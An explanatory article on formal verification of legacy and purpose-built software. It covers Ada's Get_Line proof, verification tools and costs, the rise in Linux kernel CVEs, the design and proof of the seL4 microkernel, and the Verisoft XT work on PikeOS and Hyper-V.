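# Verifying Legacy Code and Building Verified Systems from Scratch

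## What it takes to prove a program correct, before or after it is written

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves. A test runs the program on some inputs and checks the results, whereas a proof covers every input. Someone must first write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do or must never do. Most software in use has no such statement. Its programmers worked from documents in ordinary language, or from no documents, and relied on testing.

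A team can design and write a program together with its specification and proof, which is called verifying it from scratch. Or it can start from legacy code, which here means code that already exists, is usually in service, and was designed without proof in mind. Proving properties of such code is called post-hoc verification, or retrofitting proofs. Both approaches use the same logic and largely the same tools, but they differ in how far the people doing the proof may change the program to suit it.

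### Contracts and invariants

People prove large programs correct in pieces, usually one function at a time. They usually specify each function with a contract, which has a precondition that must hold whenever other code calls the function and a postcondition that must hold when the function returns. In a modular proof, the verifier proves each function against its own contract. Where one function calls another, the proof uses only the called function's contract, not its code, and must show that the called function's precondition holds there.

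A loop may run any number of times, so the standard way to reason about one is with a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. By induction, the condition is still true after the last pass, however many there were.

The prover needs loop invariants and contracts for internal functions, even though the customer for a proof cares only about the specification of the whole program. These auxiliary annotations account for much of the work. Beckert, Bormer and Grahl, in *Deductive Verification of Legacy Code*, collected ratios of specification to executable code from earlier projects: 3 to 1 counted in tokens, 4 to 1 in lines, and almost 11 to 1 in lines of proof script.

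### A small example: Get_Line

Get_Line is part of the standard library of Ada, a programming language much used in safety-critical systems. The Ada Rapporteur Group's *Annotated Ada Reference Manual* describes it in plain English as reading successive characters from a file and putting them into successive places of a result. AdaCore's *Formal Verification of Legacy Code* (2016) describes how Get_Line failed and what a subsequent attempt to prove it correct revealed. AdaCore had an interest in the outcome because it develops SPARK, a subset of Ada with its own prover.

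The code had worked for about ten years when a partner of AdaCore reported that Get_Line raised an error on certain files. The error occurred when the last line was, for example, 499, 500 or 1000 characters long and had no newline at its end. Get_Line collects text in an intermediate buffer and, when the buffer fills up, calls a helper to fetch the rest of the line. If the file ended just as the buffer filled up, the helper tried to read past the end of the file.

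An AdaCore engineer patched the fault and challenged the SPARK team to check the patch. The team first wrote down the missing precondition, which forbids calling the line reader or its helper on a file with nothing left to read. The prover could not establish this condition everywhere, and the team found that another place in the code needed the same correction.

To prove more than that, the team needed an environment model, a stand-in for the file system around the code. They used two ghost variables, which exist only for the proof, to represent the whole file (*f*) and the current reading position (*p*). The library's core procedure fills a buffer supplied by its caller, with places numbered *a* to *b*, and sets *Last* to the number of the last place it filled. In ordinary notation, AdaCore's contract for it is as follows.

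- Precondition: the file has at least one character left at *p*.
- If the buffer has no places at all (*b* < *a*), then *Last* = *a* − 1.
- Otherwise *Last* lies between *a* − 1 and *b*, and for every *i* from *a* to *Last*, place *i* of the buffer holds the character *f*(*p* + *i* − *a*).
- In that same case the new position is *p′* = *p* + *Last* − *a* + 1, and either the buffer is full (*Last* = *b*) or *f*(*p′*) is a newline or the end of the file.

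AdaCore mentions loop invariants without printing them, but the code makes it fairly clear what one of them has to be. The 2010 source file, the Free Software Foundation's *Ada.Text_IO.Get_Line*, fetches text in chunks of up to 79 characters and keeps a counter *N* of the free places left. While *N* is at least 80, it fetches another chunk; if the line has ended it sets *N* to 0, and otherwise it subtracts 79. An invariant that fits is:

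*N* = *b* − *Last*, or the line has ended and *N* = 0.

Before the first pass, *Last* is *a* − 1 and *N* is *b* − *a* + 1, so the equation holds. A pass that fills its chunk raises *Last* by 79 and lowers *N* by 79, so the equation still holds. Because the loop runs only when at least 80 places are free, the equation also ensures that copying 79 characters cannot overrun the caller's buffer. The proof needs another invariant to show that the characters copied so far match the file.

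While working toward a complete proof, the team found two more bugs. One was a small error in how the code reads from a file. Before each read, the code fills the first *N* positions of its internal 80-character buffer with newlines. The C library function fgets then writes up to *N* − 1 characters from the file, followed by a zero byte. The code looks for the first newline. If that newline came from the file, the zero byte comes right after it. If it is leftover filler, the zero byte comes right before it, and the code must reduce the count by one. To distinguish the two cases, the code inspected the position after the newline, but checked only that this position was within the 80-character buffer.

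If *N* is 10 and the file has 8 characters left, places 1 to 8 hold text, place 9 holds the zero, and place 10 holds a filler newline. The code then inspects place 11, which has not been written during this call. If that place happens to contain a zero, the code treats the filler as a real end of line and returns 9 characters instead of 8. The Free Software Foundation's corrected file fixes this just by comparing against *N* instead of the buffer's full length. The other bug left *Last* without a value when the caller supplied an empty buffer. Both bugs date from a 2010 change that made the function faster and, according to the attached note, did not affect behaviour or require a new test.

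After the repairs, the prover established that Get_Line fulfils its contract. AdaCore states that the proof covers a slightly simplified version, without the logic for page marks, and that it assumes the contracts of fgets and the other C functions. The team tested those contracts on simulated versions of the functions, which it wrote itself, but did not prove the C code.

Those assumptions belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. It normally includes the specification, the model of the hardware and the proof checker. People most easily overlook the specification. In 2017, Kolden's *Weird Bug in Get_Line* reported the same failure from an older installation, and another programmer, Jeffrey Carter, replied that the Ada standard defines a text file as one whose last line has a terminator. On a strict reading, the failing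 files were invalid and the original fault was not a bug. Carter thought a library built on that reading would be useless on most systems. Still, someone who had taken the standard's definition as a precondition could have proved the code free of this failure without changing it.

For larger systems, verifiers often replace a single contract with refinement, which is a proof that a more abstract description allows every behaviour of the detailed program. An abstract Get_Line might read a whole line in one step, while the real one works through chunks and buffers. If people then prove from the abstract description that something never happens, the conclusion also holds for the real program. Secrecy needs separate care because it depends on comparing different runs of the program.

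### Four kinds of tool

Proof assistants, such as Isabelle and Coq, check proofs that people construct. Ernst (2005), in *Verification for legacy programs*, describes the two kinds of input that users must supply: lemmas, which are facts about the program that the main proof relies on, and tactics, which specify the next step, such as splitting into cases or using induction. A proof assistant can handle almost any property that can be expressed mathematically, but using one takes expert labour because machine-checked proofs need many steps that a human reader would accept as obvious.

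With an annotation-based prover, the user writes contracts and invariants into the source code, and the tool turns them into logical formulas for automatic solvers. SPARK works this way for Ada, and VCC for C. The user writes little or no proof script, but has to find annotations strong enough for the solvers to succeed. Beckert and colleagues point out that a failed proof may mean that the program is wrong, that an annotation is missing, or only that the search was ineffective.

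Model checking requires less of the user, who supplies the property to check and, usually, a model of the environment. Taghdiri and Jackson (2005), in *Inferring Specifications to Detect Errors in Code*, describe the typical software model checker as extracting a state machine from the code and exploring its states. If the checker reaches a forbidden state, it can print the run that led there. The obstacle is the number of states, since ten 32-bit variables alone have 2³²⁰ combinations of values. Tools therefore merge states or stop at a limit. Stopping at a limit gives a bounded proof, which covers all inputs and runs up to a stated size but none larger.

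Abstract interpretation runs a program on approximations instead of exact values. If *x* lies between 0 and 10, an analyser that tracks only ranges computes that *x* + 1 lies between 1 and 11. It can cover all runs of a large program this way with hardly any annotation. But ranges lose information. If the program divides by *x* − *x* + 1, the same analyser computes a range from −9 to 11 for the divisor. That range contains zero, so the analyser raises a false alarm about division by zero, although the true value is always 1. The user then has to sort real errors from false alarms or refine the approximation.

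### Which property, and at what cost

The weakest property in common use is the absence of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or writing outside an array. The user does not have to specify these errors because the programming language already defines them. Correct use of an interface is a more specific property, covering rules about which operations code may call and when, such as never reading past the end of a file. Functional correctness is much stronger and means that the program does everything its full specification requires, on every input.

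Security properties do not fit neatly at the top of this scale, because some of them compare one run of a program with another. Beckert and colleagues worked on sElect, an electronic voting system in which the server may publish only each candidate's total. Secrecy here means that any two elections with the same totals look identical from outside, regardless of who cast which vote, so proving that the server adds up the votes correctly does not prove secrecy.

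Dross, Foliard and colleagues, in *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, arrange the properties that SPARK can establish in five levels. Stone means only that the code keeps to the SPARK subset. Bronze adds that every variable has a value before use, Silver the absence of run-time errors, Gold the proof of selected key properties, and Platinum full functional correctness. They also give costs from trials on existing code at Thales, a French defence and electronics company, and the costs vary so widely that a figure for "verification" with no property attached is close to meaningless:

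| Existing code at Thales | Goal | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 lines of control software | No run-time errors | Under one person-day |
| The same 7,000 lines | Contracts for safety rules | Under one further person-day |
| Generated code for packing and unpacking data | No run-time errors | Under half a person-day per few hundred lines |
| The same generated code | One property about buffer overflows | Two person-days |
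| About 300,000 lines | Conversion to the SPARK subset | Unfinished after five person-days |

In another trial, an experienced engineer took less than an hour to set up a test for a numerical routine of under ten lines, and roughly ten times as long to write contracts for a proof. The contract was as long and complex as the routine, and Thales dropped the idea of proving key properties of numerical code any time soon. These are single trials on different programs, and some of the people reporting them work for AdaCore. The code was mostly Ada, whose rules exclude many errors that C permits, so the low figures are a poor guide to C.

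### What can be done with code that exists

An owner of legacy code can try to prove it correct as it stands. This preserves the behaviour users depend on, but the prover has to cope with whatever the original programmers did. The chapter on the PikeOS and Hyper-V kernels discusses why that is often so hard.

Restructuring keeps the program but changes its form. AdaCore did a little of this with Get_Line, hiding raw memory addresses behind a small typed procedure so that a contract could describe the copying of characters. Thales had to remove or encapsulate pointers throughout. Every such edit can introduce errors or make the code worse. Dross and colleagues report guidance to refuse changes whose only benefit is fewer messages from the tool.

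A third option is to leave the code unproved and prove that its faults cannot reach the parts that matter. Dross and colleagues describe SHOLIS, a system whose developers proved the critical functions fully correct but proved only the absence of run-time errors in the less critical ones. Contracts listed the shared data that each routine could access, and the tools checked that the code kept to those lists. An operating-system kernel can provide similar isolation through memory protection. The best-known kernel for this approach is seL4, which its developers wrote to be proved.

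Finally, the owner can replace the code. Beckert and colleagues grant that rewriting may take less effort than post-hoc verification if the aim is full functional correctness of a whole system, but they think it is rarely the best choice in practice. The new version has to be as fast and maintainable as the old, the team's knowledge and documentation lose most of their value, and the owner often needs to verify only a few properties of a few important parts. They add that a proof can't simply replace the trust a system has earned through years of use, although Get_Line, which had been in use for ten years, shows the limits of that trust.

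### The programs that cannot wait

Ernst argued in 2005 that, in the long run, people should write programs with verification in mind, because such programs avoid features that are hard to verify and come with full specifications. But he noted that not everyone will do this, and that the programs in existing infrastructure need verification in the meantime. Where specifications are missing, he proposed inferring likely ones by running the program. His tool, Daikon, records the values of variables during tests and reports properties that held in every run, such as a list always being in order. A prover can then try to establish these properties for all possible runs. In proofs of three distributed algorithms, such properties reduced the user's interaction with the proof assistants by about 90%. These were algorithms rather than large legacy systems, and a property inferred from runs describes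 what the program did, which is not always what its users want.

The infrastructure has since grown, and the Linux operating-system kernel now has over 40 million lines of code after 35 years of development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). Through much of the 6.x series, each release fixed about 500 CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. The count passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2, and in August 2026 it was heading for 2,000, mainly because people are using AI tools to find flaws in old code. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that 432 kernel CVEs appeared in two days in July.

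Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable releases and published the CVE figures, confirmed that they count flaws fixed in a release, not new ones, according to the Russian-language report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). The fourfold increase therefore does not mean that the kernel has become four times as dangerous. The threshold for a CVE number is also low, since any fix touching confidentiality, integrity or availability can receive one, as SC Media notes. Most of the flaws are minor and many are in old or obscure drivers, according to the Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). However, Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes a contributor alarmed by a run of serious flaws that year, including Copy Fail and Dirty Frag.

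Even flaws that pose little danger create work for maintainers. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of 648 patches in one development cycle were low-priority work driven by AI, and called his team "completely overwhelmed". Some maintainers have chosen to delete old code, which takes less work than proving it correct or replacing it. Tom's Hardware reports a proposal to drop nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for obsolete hardware, and the removal of an old file-system driver that by then was mainly a target for automated bug checkers.

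Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, has since seen a first sign of relief. During work on Linux 7.4, one subsystem received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, though he thought most other areas had not reached that point (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, 2026). But these fixes address only flaws that someone has found, and showing that code has no remaining flaws of even one specific kind still requires a proof.

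## seL4: a kernel written to be proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, so a single fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel is a very small kernel that provides threads, memory protection and message passing, while device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 belongs to L4, a family of microkernels known for their speed. A team at the Australian research institute NICTA designed seL4 and its proof together, and completed the proof of functional correctness on 29 July 2009, according to the project's own history. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) called it the first such proof, to their knowledge, for a complete general-purpose kernel.

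### Why the team did not prove L4 itself

The researchers began with an existing kernel, L4, which looked like a good candidate because it had only about 10,000 lines, industry already used it, and its manual was unusually detailed. *OS Verification -- Now!* (Tuch, Klein and Heiser, 2005) describes a pilot project in which a final-year undergraduate turned much of that manual into a formal specification. The manual proved incomplete or ambiguous in many places and inconsistent in a few, so the team sometimes had to ask the kernel's designers or read the source code to settle what the kernel was supposed to do. A specification taken from code can copy the code's mistakes.

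The team then chose the part of L4 that maps pages of memory from one program to another, about 5% of the source. They derived a new version from its data structures and algorithms, with only some of its functions, and worked on proving that instead of the original code. They were free to change whatever fell outside a safe subset of C++. This took about 1.5 person-years, including time spent working out a method, and about 14,000 lines of specification and proof. Tuch and colleagues estimated that all of L4 would take about 20 person-years, and thought such a project could succeed only if the team was allowed to change the implementation.

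By 2007 the group was designing a new kernel. Elphinstone, Klein and colleagues explained why in *Kernel Development for High Assurance*, drawing partly on the attempt to verify L4. Extracting an abstract model from finished low-level code can be extremely difficult, because the code does not make the expected behaviour clear and may contain bugs. A model extracted afterwards also comes too late to improve the design. The group had other motives besides ease of proof. seL4 controls access through capabilities, unforgeable tokens that entitle the holder to use a particular object, and most earlier L4 kernels had nothing like them. It also lets programs control the memory the kernel uses on their behalf, mainly so that designers can guarantee how much each program consumes.

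Other researchers did try to verify an existing kernel. The VFiasco project started at Dresden University of Technology in 2001. *Applying source-code verification to a microkernel*, by Hohmuth, Tews and Stephens, explained that the project aimed to establish security-relevant properties of Fiasco, an L4 kernel written in C++, by reasoning about its full source code. In 2003 Tews and Hohmuth planned to specify what each module was for, then verify one module at a time. The project also needed an exact mathematical account of C++, and the publications listed by TU Dresden include work on C++ data types and on goto statements and computed jumps, as well as a 2004 master's thesis on Fiasco's message passing. According to Tews's *Robin Microhypervisor verification*, a later project took a similar approach to Nova, another C++ kernel.

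Klein and colleagues wrote that the two projects produced a precise model of a large part of C++ but did not verify substantial parts of a kernel. This is a competing team's judgement, but it points to a real disadvantage of starting from finished code. The verifier has to model whatever language features the original programmers used, while the seL4 team could agree on a subset of C in advance.

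In the late 1970s a team at UCLA simplified its Secure Unix kernel to make verification feasible, which made the kernel ten times slower. After five person-years the team had finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs. The seL4 project therefore also set a performance target, aiming to be no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

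The team described seL4's behaviour at three levels of detail. The abstract specification, about 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, defines what each system call does but not how. The executable specification, about 13,000 lines, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third level is the C code, which a tool translates into Isabelle using a formal model of the C language.

The kernel developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language that requires programs to make their side effects explicit. They linked the prototype to a hardware simulator and ran real programs on it, while a tool translated it into Isabelle to produce the executable specification. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because Haskell needs a runtime system that is much bigger than seL4 and would itself need a proof, and because automatic translation into C would have ruled out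 most low-level optimisation.

Two refinement proofs connect the three levels. Suppose that a relation *R* says which abstract state σ corresponds to which detailed state *s*. The verifier has to show:

If *R*(σ, *s*) holds and the detailed system can step from *s* to *s′*, then the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ such that *R*(σ′, *s′*) holds.

If both systems start in corresponding states, then by induction every run of the detailed system has a matching abstract run. The team proved that the system with the executable specification (*E*) refines the one with the abstract specification (*A*), and that the system with the C code (*C*) refines *E*. Therefore *C* refines *A*. In all three systems, programs outside the kernel can make any change to memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

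The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, is a convenient example. In the abstract specification, it picks any runnable thread, or else the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification searches one queue per priority, starting with the highest. If it finds a thread that cannot run, it removes that thread from the queue and continues. If it finds no runnable thread, it switches to the idle thread. Refinement holds for this step because the search has just checked that the chosen thread is runnable, so the abstract scheduler could have picked the same one. If the search found no runnable thread, the abstract scheduler could have picked the idle thread.

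This example also shows how much a proof's guarantees depend on the specification. Even a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy this part of the abstract specification. Any guarantee about priorities must come from the executable specification, which defines them and which the C code has also been proved to follow.

The refinement proofs, together with proofs that no operation fails or runs forever, imply that seL4 never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always returns from a system call, provided that the assumptions hold. In 2009 those assumptions included the correctness of the compiler, the 600 lines of assembly, the hardware, the cache management and the 1,200 lines of C startup code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, therefore counted 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick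 and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team later proved that the compiled binary matches the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler but left the other assumptions in place.

### A one-line check and the invariants behind it

Most of the proof establishes invariants rather than showing that the levels match. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement. An invariant of a shared data structure takes a lot of work to prove because the verifier must show that no pointer operation anywhere in the kernel can break it.

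Reusing memory shows why the kernel needs so many invariants. Before seL4 turns a block of free memory into a new object, it must be certain that nothing in the system still refers to an old object there. Because searching the whole system would be slow, the kernel keeps a tree that records which capability came from which, and checks only whether the block's capability has any children. In C, this check is a simple pointer comparison.

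The comparison is enough because three invariants hold throughout the kernel. First, any capability to an object inside the block is a descendant of the block's own capability in the tree, so if the block's capability has no children, no capability points to an object inside the block. Second, any object that contains references to other objects has at least one capability to it, so any objects left in the block contain no references. Third, if object *x* refers to object *y*, following references from *y* leads back to *x*. Since the objects left in the block contain no references, nothing refers to them, and the kernel can safely reuse the memory.

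A programmer working on an ordinary kernel might rely on the same reasoning without writing it down. Anyone who later verified that kernel would spend much of their effort recovering the reasoning from the code.

### Decisions taken for the proof

Interrupts were the most difficult design question. Suppose the kernel runs step *A* and then step *B*, and a device can interrupt between them. *A* must then leave the kernel in a state that works for every possible interrupt handler, and every handler must preserve what *B* needs. If interrupts can arrive anywhere, the verifier must prove this throughout the code. Disabling interrupts altogether would remove the problem, but a device might then wait far too long for a response.

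seL4 keeps interrupts off for most of the time it spends in the kernel, and long operations check for them at a few chosen points. If one is waiting, the kernel abandons the operation, leaves through its normal exit, handles the interrupt and starts the operation again. The restart checks all the preconditions afresh, so the verifier has no special interrupted state to reason about. Deleting a large object can take too long to repeat from the beginning, so the kernel records its progress in the last remaining capability to that object.

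The other decisions simplified the proof in more direct ways:

| Decision | What it saved the verifier |
|---|---|
| The verified kernel uses one processor and one stack, and does not switch threads in the middle of an operation | Showing that each operation is safe whatever other kernel activity runs partway through it |
| Drivers run outside the kernel, apart from a simple timer | Proving driver code along with the kernel |
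| Programs outside the kernel decide how to divide up memory | Proving that the policy is sensible, as well as that the mechanism works |
| Every address space contains a fixed window onto the kernel's memory | Handling page faults inside the kernel |
| Most calls first check their arguments without changing anything, then carry out an operation that cannot fail | Re-proving invariants during the checks, and reasoning about how to undo half-finished work |
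| The C code never takes the address of a local variable | Considering whether a write through a pointer might change a local variable |
| The C code has no goto, no calls through function pointers and no switch cases that run into each other | Modelling these features of C |
| A tool generates the code that packs several values into one machine word, along with its proof | Proving each piece of shifting and masking by hand |

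The ban on taking the address of a local variable affected the programmers most, because C code commonly uses such addresses to return large results. They avoided the technique where they could, and otherwise used pointers to global variables.

These restrictions slowed seL4 only slightly in ordinary use. The standard measure of a microkernel's speed is the number of processor cycles it needs to deliver a short message. In 2009 seL4 took 224 cycles, while a commercial L4 kernel with hand-written assembly took 206 on the same board. The proof did not yet cover the fast C routine that seL4 used to achieve this time, and when the team verified the routine, they found a few defects in rare cases. Fixing these raised the figure to 259, but by 2014 further work had reduced it to 227. The best unverified version took 188, so the verified kernel was still somewhat slower.

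Worst-case response time suffered more. The safe upper bound on interrupt delay was 481 microseconds, while makers of commercial real-time systems typically claim a few microseconds. Klein and colleagues pointed out that those systems usually lack memory protection and that their makers base such claims mostly on testing, but accepted that seL4 was about ten times slower here than it needed to be. Checking for interrupts in more places would have required further invariants, most of them hard to prove.

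### What the proof cost

Published figures for seL4 range from 20 to 25 person-years because they count different things. The breakdown in the 2014 paper is the most useful:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General tools, proof libraries and the formal treatment of C | 9 |
| The abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
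| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The figure of about 20 covers specification, proof and tools but not building the kernel. Trustworthy Systems gave about 25 for everything, including research. None of these totals includes the later proofs about security, the compiled binary and system configuration, which bring the sum to about 31. The proof scripts had 200,000 lines in 2009, or about 23 for every line of C. By 2014 the project was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications.

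About 9 of the 22.7 person-years therefore went into work that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years, 2 for the kernel and 6 for the proof. This is twice what a standard model for estimating software effort predicts for a kernel of this size with no proof. The proof work specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years, so the team expected to cut even this part by nearly half on a second attempt. That seems plausible for the same people using the same method, but the forecast comes from the team that developed the method.

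The 2005 estimate for verifying L4 was 20 person-years including tools, almost exactly what seL4's proof took. L4 itself might have taken a different amount of work, because seL4 was designed to be proved and its team kept changing it as they went along.

During the first refinement, the seL4 team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. Only about half of these fixed errors in the design or algorithms, while the rest made the proof easier. The second refinement exposed 144 defects in the C code, after student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had found 16. The team also made 54 changes to the C code purely for the sake of the proof. Klein and colleagues considered the freedom to rearrange code essential to finishing in the available time. A team verifying a kernel already in use would have had to work around many of these obstacles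 in the proof, or persuade the kernel's owners to accept the changes.

The defects in the C code were mostly simple mistakes, such as typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one part of the code checked for null instead. Many of these errors could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. None reflected a flawed algorithm, because the first refinement had already removed those flaws, which included missing checks on user-supplied values and side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation.

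Splitting the proof into two refinements let the team do the difficult reasoning between the two specifications, where they found it easier than reasoning about C, and avoid proving any invariants directly on the C code. This depended on an executable specification that the programmers had followed closely. Existing kernels rarely come with one, so a project to verify legacy code has to write one or prove the invariants on the C code itself.

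### What later changes cost

A kernel in use keeps changing, and each change can invalidate part of the proof. A proof checker runs after every change to seL4's code, models or proofs and identifies which parts of the proof need repair. The cost of the repair depends much more on how many invariants a change affects than on its length:

| Change to seL4 | Effort to repair or extend the proof |
|---|---|
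| A small local optimisation that took a day to write | 2–3 days |
| A new call that combines a short series of existing ones | Under a week |
| The fast routine for delivering messages | 5 months |
| A new way of managing the scheduler's queues | 9 months |
| Single-use capabilities for replying to messages | About 1 year |
| Interrupts, ARM page tables and address spaces | 1.5–2 years |

*All figures are for one person's full-time work.*

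Adding reply capabilities changed less than 5% of the code but required 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, but it created and deleted reply capabilities while delivering messages. Some facts the verifiers now needed turned out to be false, so they had to weaken existing invariants or prove special cases.

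The scheduler change is an example of how speeding up one part of the kernel can add work elsewhere. The original scheduler could find threads in its queue that were unable to run, and in the worst case it had to discard a great many of them. The new design keeps such threads out of the queue. This makes the search quick, but all the rest of the kernel has to preserve the invariant that every queued thread is runnable.

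Because of the effort involved, the developers tried out changes in a separate branch and moved them into the main kernel only after discussing them with the verification team. In 2014, several improvements to response times still needed a proof. However, the developers no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

The existing proof also reduced the work needed for some new proofs. To show that a program cannot change anything without permission, the team had to reason only about the abstract specification, because refinement carries this property down to the C code. This took 7.4 person-months, which they estimated was a tenth of what a proof on the source code would have needed.

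Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months. Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality because, as with the voting system sElect, secrecy depends on comparing different runs of a program. If the specification allows either of two outcomes, a kernel that chooses between them based on someone's secret still satisfies the specification. The team first proved confidentiality for the parts of the kernel where the specification left no such choice visible to users. They then spent about ten months removing the remaining choices from the abstract specification and updating the earlier proofs, before extending the confidentiality proof to the whole kernel.

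### Running legacy software on a proved kernel

These security proofs are also useful to owners of legacy code who have no prospect of verifying it. Tuch and colleagues had already described the idea in 2005. A large existing system such as Linux runs without its usual privileges, as one program among others, while a small kernel underneath isolates it from the critical components. The verifier can then ignore the large system's internal behavior and consider only what it is permitted to do.

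DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Several members of the seL4 team described the work in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). The engineers changed the software on the helicopter's mission computer in stages. They first put existing software into a virtual machine running on seL4. This step alone adds little protection, since a fault in one part can still reach everything else in the same virtual machine. They then divided the software into separate compartments and moved critical parts out of Linux to run directly on the kernel.

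Professional attackers were then given full control of the compartment that held the camera software, but they could not break out or interfere with the rest of the mission computer. During a February 2017 flight with a safety pilot aboard, the helicopter came under attack from its own camera software and from an infected USB stick. The attack took over some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

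None of this proves anything about the camera software, which may have as many bugs as before. It can still crash, and it can send false data through any channel the designers left open. A critical component that relies on this data may do the wrong thing even though the kernel has worked correctly. The components outside Linux also need their own assurance, because running directly on seL4 does not make a program correct.

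The kernel proof does show that if the designers have given the camera's compartment no capability for the flight software's memory, no code in that compartment can write to that memory, whatever an attacker does there. The attackers' failure is weaker evidence for this than the theorem, since they had limited time and could try only the attacks they thought of. But their attempts also tested things outside the kernel proof, such as how the engineers had divided up the system.

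The division has to be right, because seL4 can enforce a bad policy as effectively as a good one. While proving confidentiality, the team found many channels through which information could pass between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. They closed one by changing the scheduler and documented how to configure a system to avoid most of the others. The designer also has to use a version of the kernel that the proof covers. In 2014 it covered only the versions for ARMv6 and ARMv7 processors. The version for Intel processors had no proof, and an experimental multicore version had only a partial argument to support it.

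## PikeOS and Hyper-V: proving commercial kernels after they were written

While the seL4 team was designing a kernel around its proof, a research project called Verisoft XT set out to verify two commercial kernels that were already in use. The project ran from 2007 to 2010 and was funded by the German research ministry. One kernel was Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, which runs directly on the hardware and lets several operating systems share one machine. The other was PikeOS, an L4-based microkernel that the German company SYSGO sells for embedded systems, including those in aircraft. Both teams used VCC, an annotation-based prover for C that Microsoft developed during the project. They verified important parts of both kernels but did not complete the verification of either.

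### Why the project took on finished code

An earlier project, Verisoft, started in 2003 and built a whole computer system, from the processor through the compiler and kernel to an email program, in order to prove it correct. Bormer (2014), in *Advancing Deductive Program-Level Verification for Real-World Application*, reports that the researchers had simplified some components to make the proofs easier, and that when they first assembled the system, the email program updated its screen too slowly to be usable. The proofs also needed so much human guidance that the cost would have put off industrial users. For the successor project, the researchers therefore chose software from industry, limited themselves to one layer of the system, and set out to build a more automatic prover.

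The goal for both kernels was functional correctness. For PikeOS, this meant a refinement theorem similar to seL4's. An abstract model of the kernel takes one step for each stretch of code that runs without interruption, and an invariant links the model's state to the real kernel's state.

The verifiers had to accept design decisions that the seL4 team had been free to avoid. PikeOS allows interruptions at many points inside the kernel to respond quickly. Hyper-V runs on several processors at once, and much of its speed depends on how it translates guest systems' memory addresses. Simple methods can slow some workloads by 50% or more, so Microsoft's programmers had written a very large algorithm with dozens of optimisations. Many of these rely on fine details of how the processor caches address translations, and the verifiers had to build the first accurate formal model of that caching before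 they could reason about the code.

### How VCC handles shared data

Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues (2009), in *VCC*, explain the method with a simplified piece of Hyper-V. A partition is the isolated environment in which one guest operating system runs, and Hyper-V may send a signal only to an active partition. The invariant for each partition *p* is:

If *p* has its signal flag set, then *p* is active.

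The function that sends a signal has the precondition that the partition is active and the postcondition that the flag is set. Inside the function, one annotation suspends the invariant, the code sets the flag, and another annotation restores the invariant. At that point VCC must prove that the invariant holds, which follows from the precondition.

This is enough if only one thread can touch the partition. In a concurrent version of the example, all the signal flags are bits in one word of a shared database, and any thread may set a bit. The invariant of partition *i* depends on bit *i* of the database, so a thread could break it without touching the partition. If the prover had to recheck every invariant in the system after every write, it could not verify one function at a time.

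VCC solves this by letting the database have an invariant about changes. A write may alter bit *i* only if it preserves the invariant of partition *i*. VCC also checks that every invariant in the program is "admissible", which means:

If a step preserves the invariants of all the objects it changes, then it also preserves this one.

This check needs only the definitions of the data types. Once it succeeds, VCC can verify a write to the database by checking only the database's own invariant, because admissibility ensures that the partitions' invariants still hold. The partition also needs a guarantee that the database will continue to exist, which the verifier supplies through another ghost object.

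All these annotations sit in the C source, and the ordinary C preprocessor removes them before compilation. The people verifying Hyper-V could therefore annotate it without changing the code that was compiled. They hoped that Microsoft's developers would eventually maintain the annotations along with the code.

### How far the two proofs got

Cohen and colleagues put Hyper-V at 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 lines of assembly. Other sources give smaller figures, perhaps because they count different parts or versions. Microsoft's *VCC* project page gives about 60,000 lines of C and assembly, and a paper also titled *VCC* gives 50,000 lines of C for the core.

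In June 2009, fourteen engineers were annotating and verifying Hyper-V. They had restarted in November 2008 because a new version of VCC's method had made the earlier annotations obsolete. Since then they had added about 13,500 lines of annotations and verified about 350 functions, or roughly 20% of the code. VCC took about 25 seconds per function on average. The engineers found that waiting more than a minute hurt their productivity, and that functions needing an hour or more were essentially intractable. One successful proof had taken about 50,000 seconds before improvements to the tools cut the time to under 1,000.

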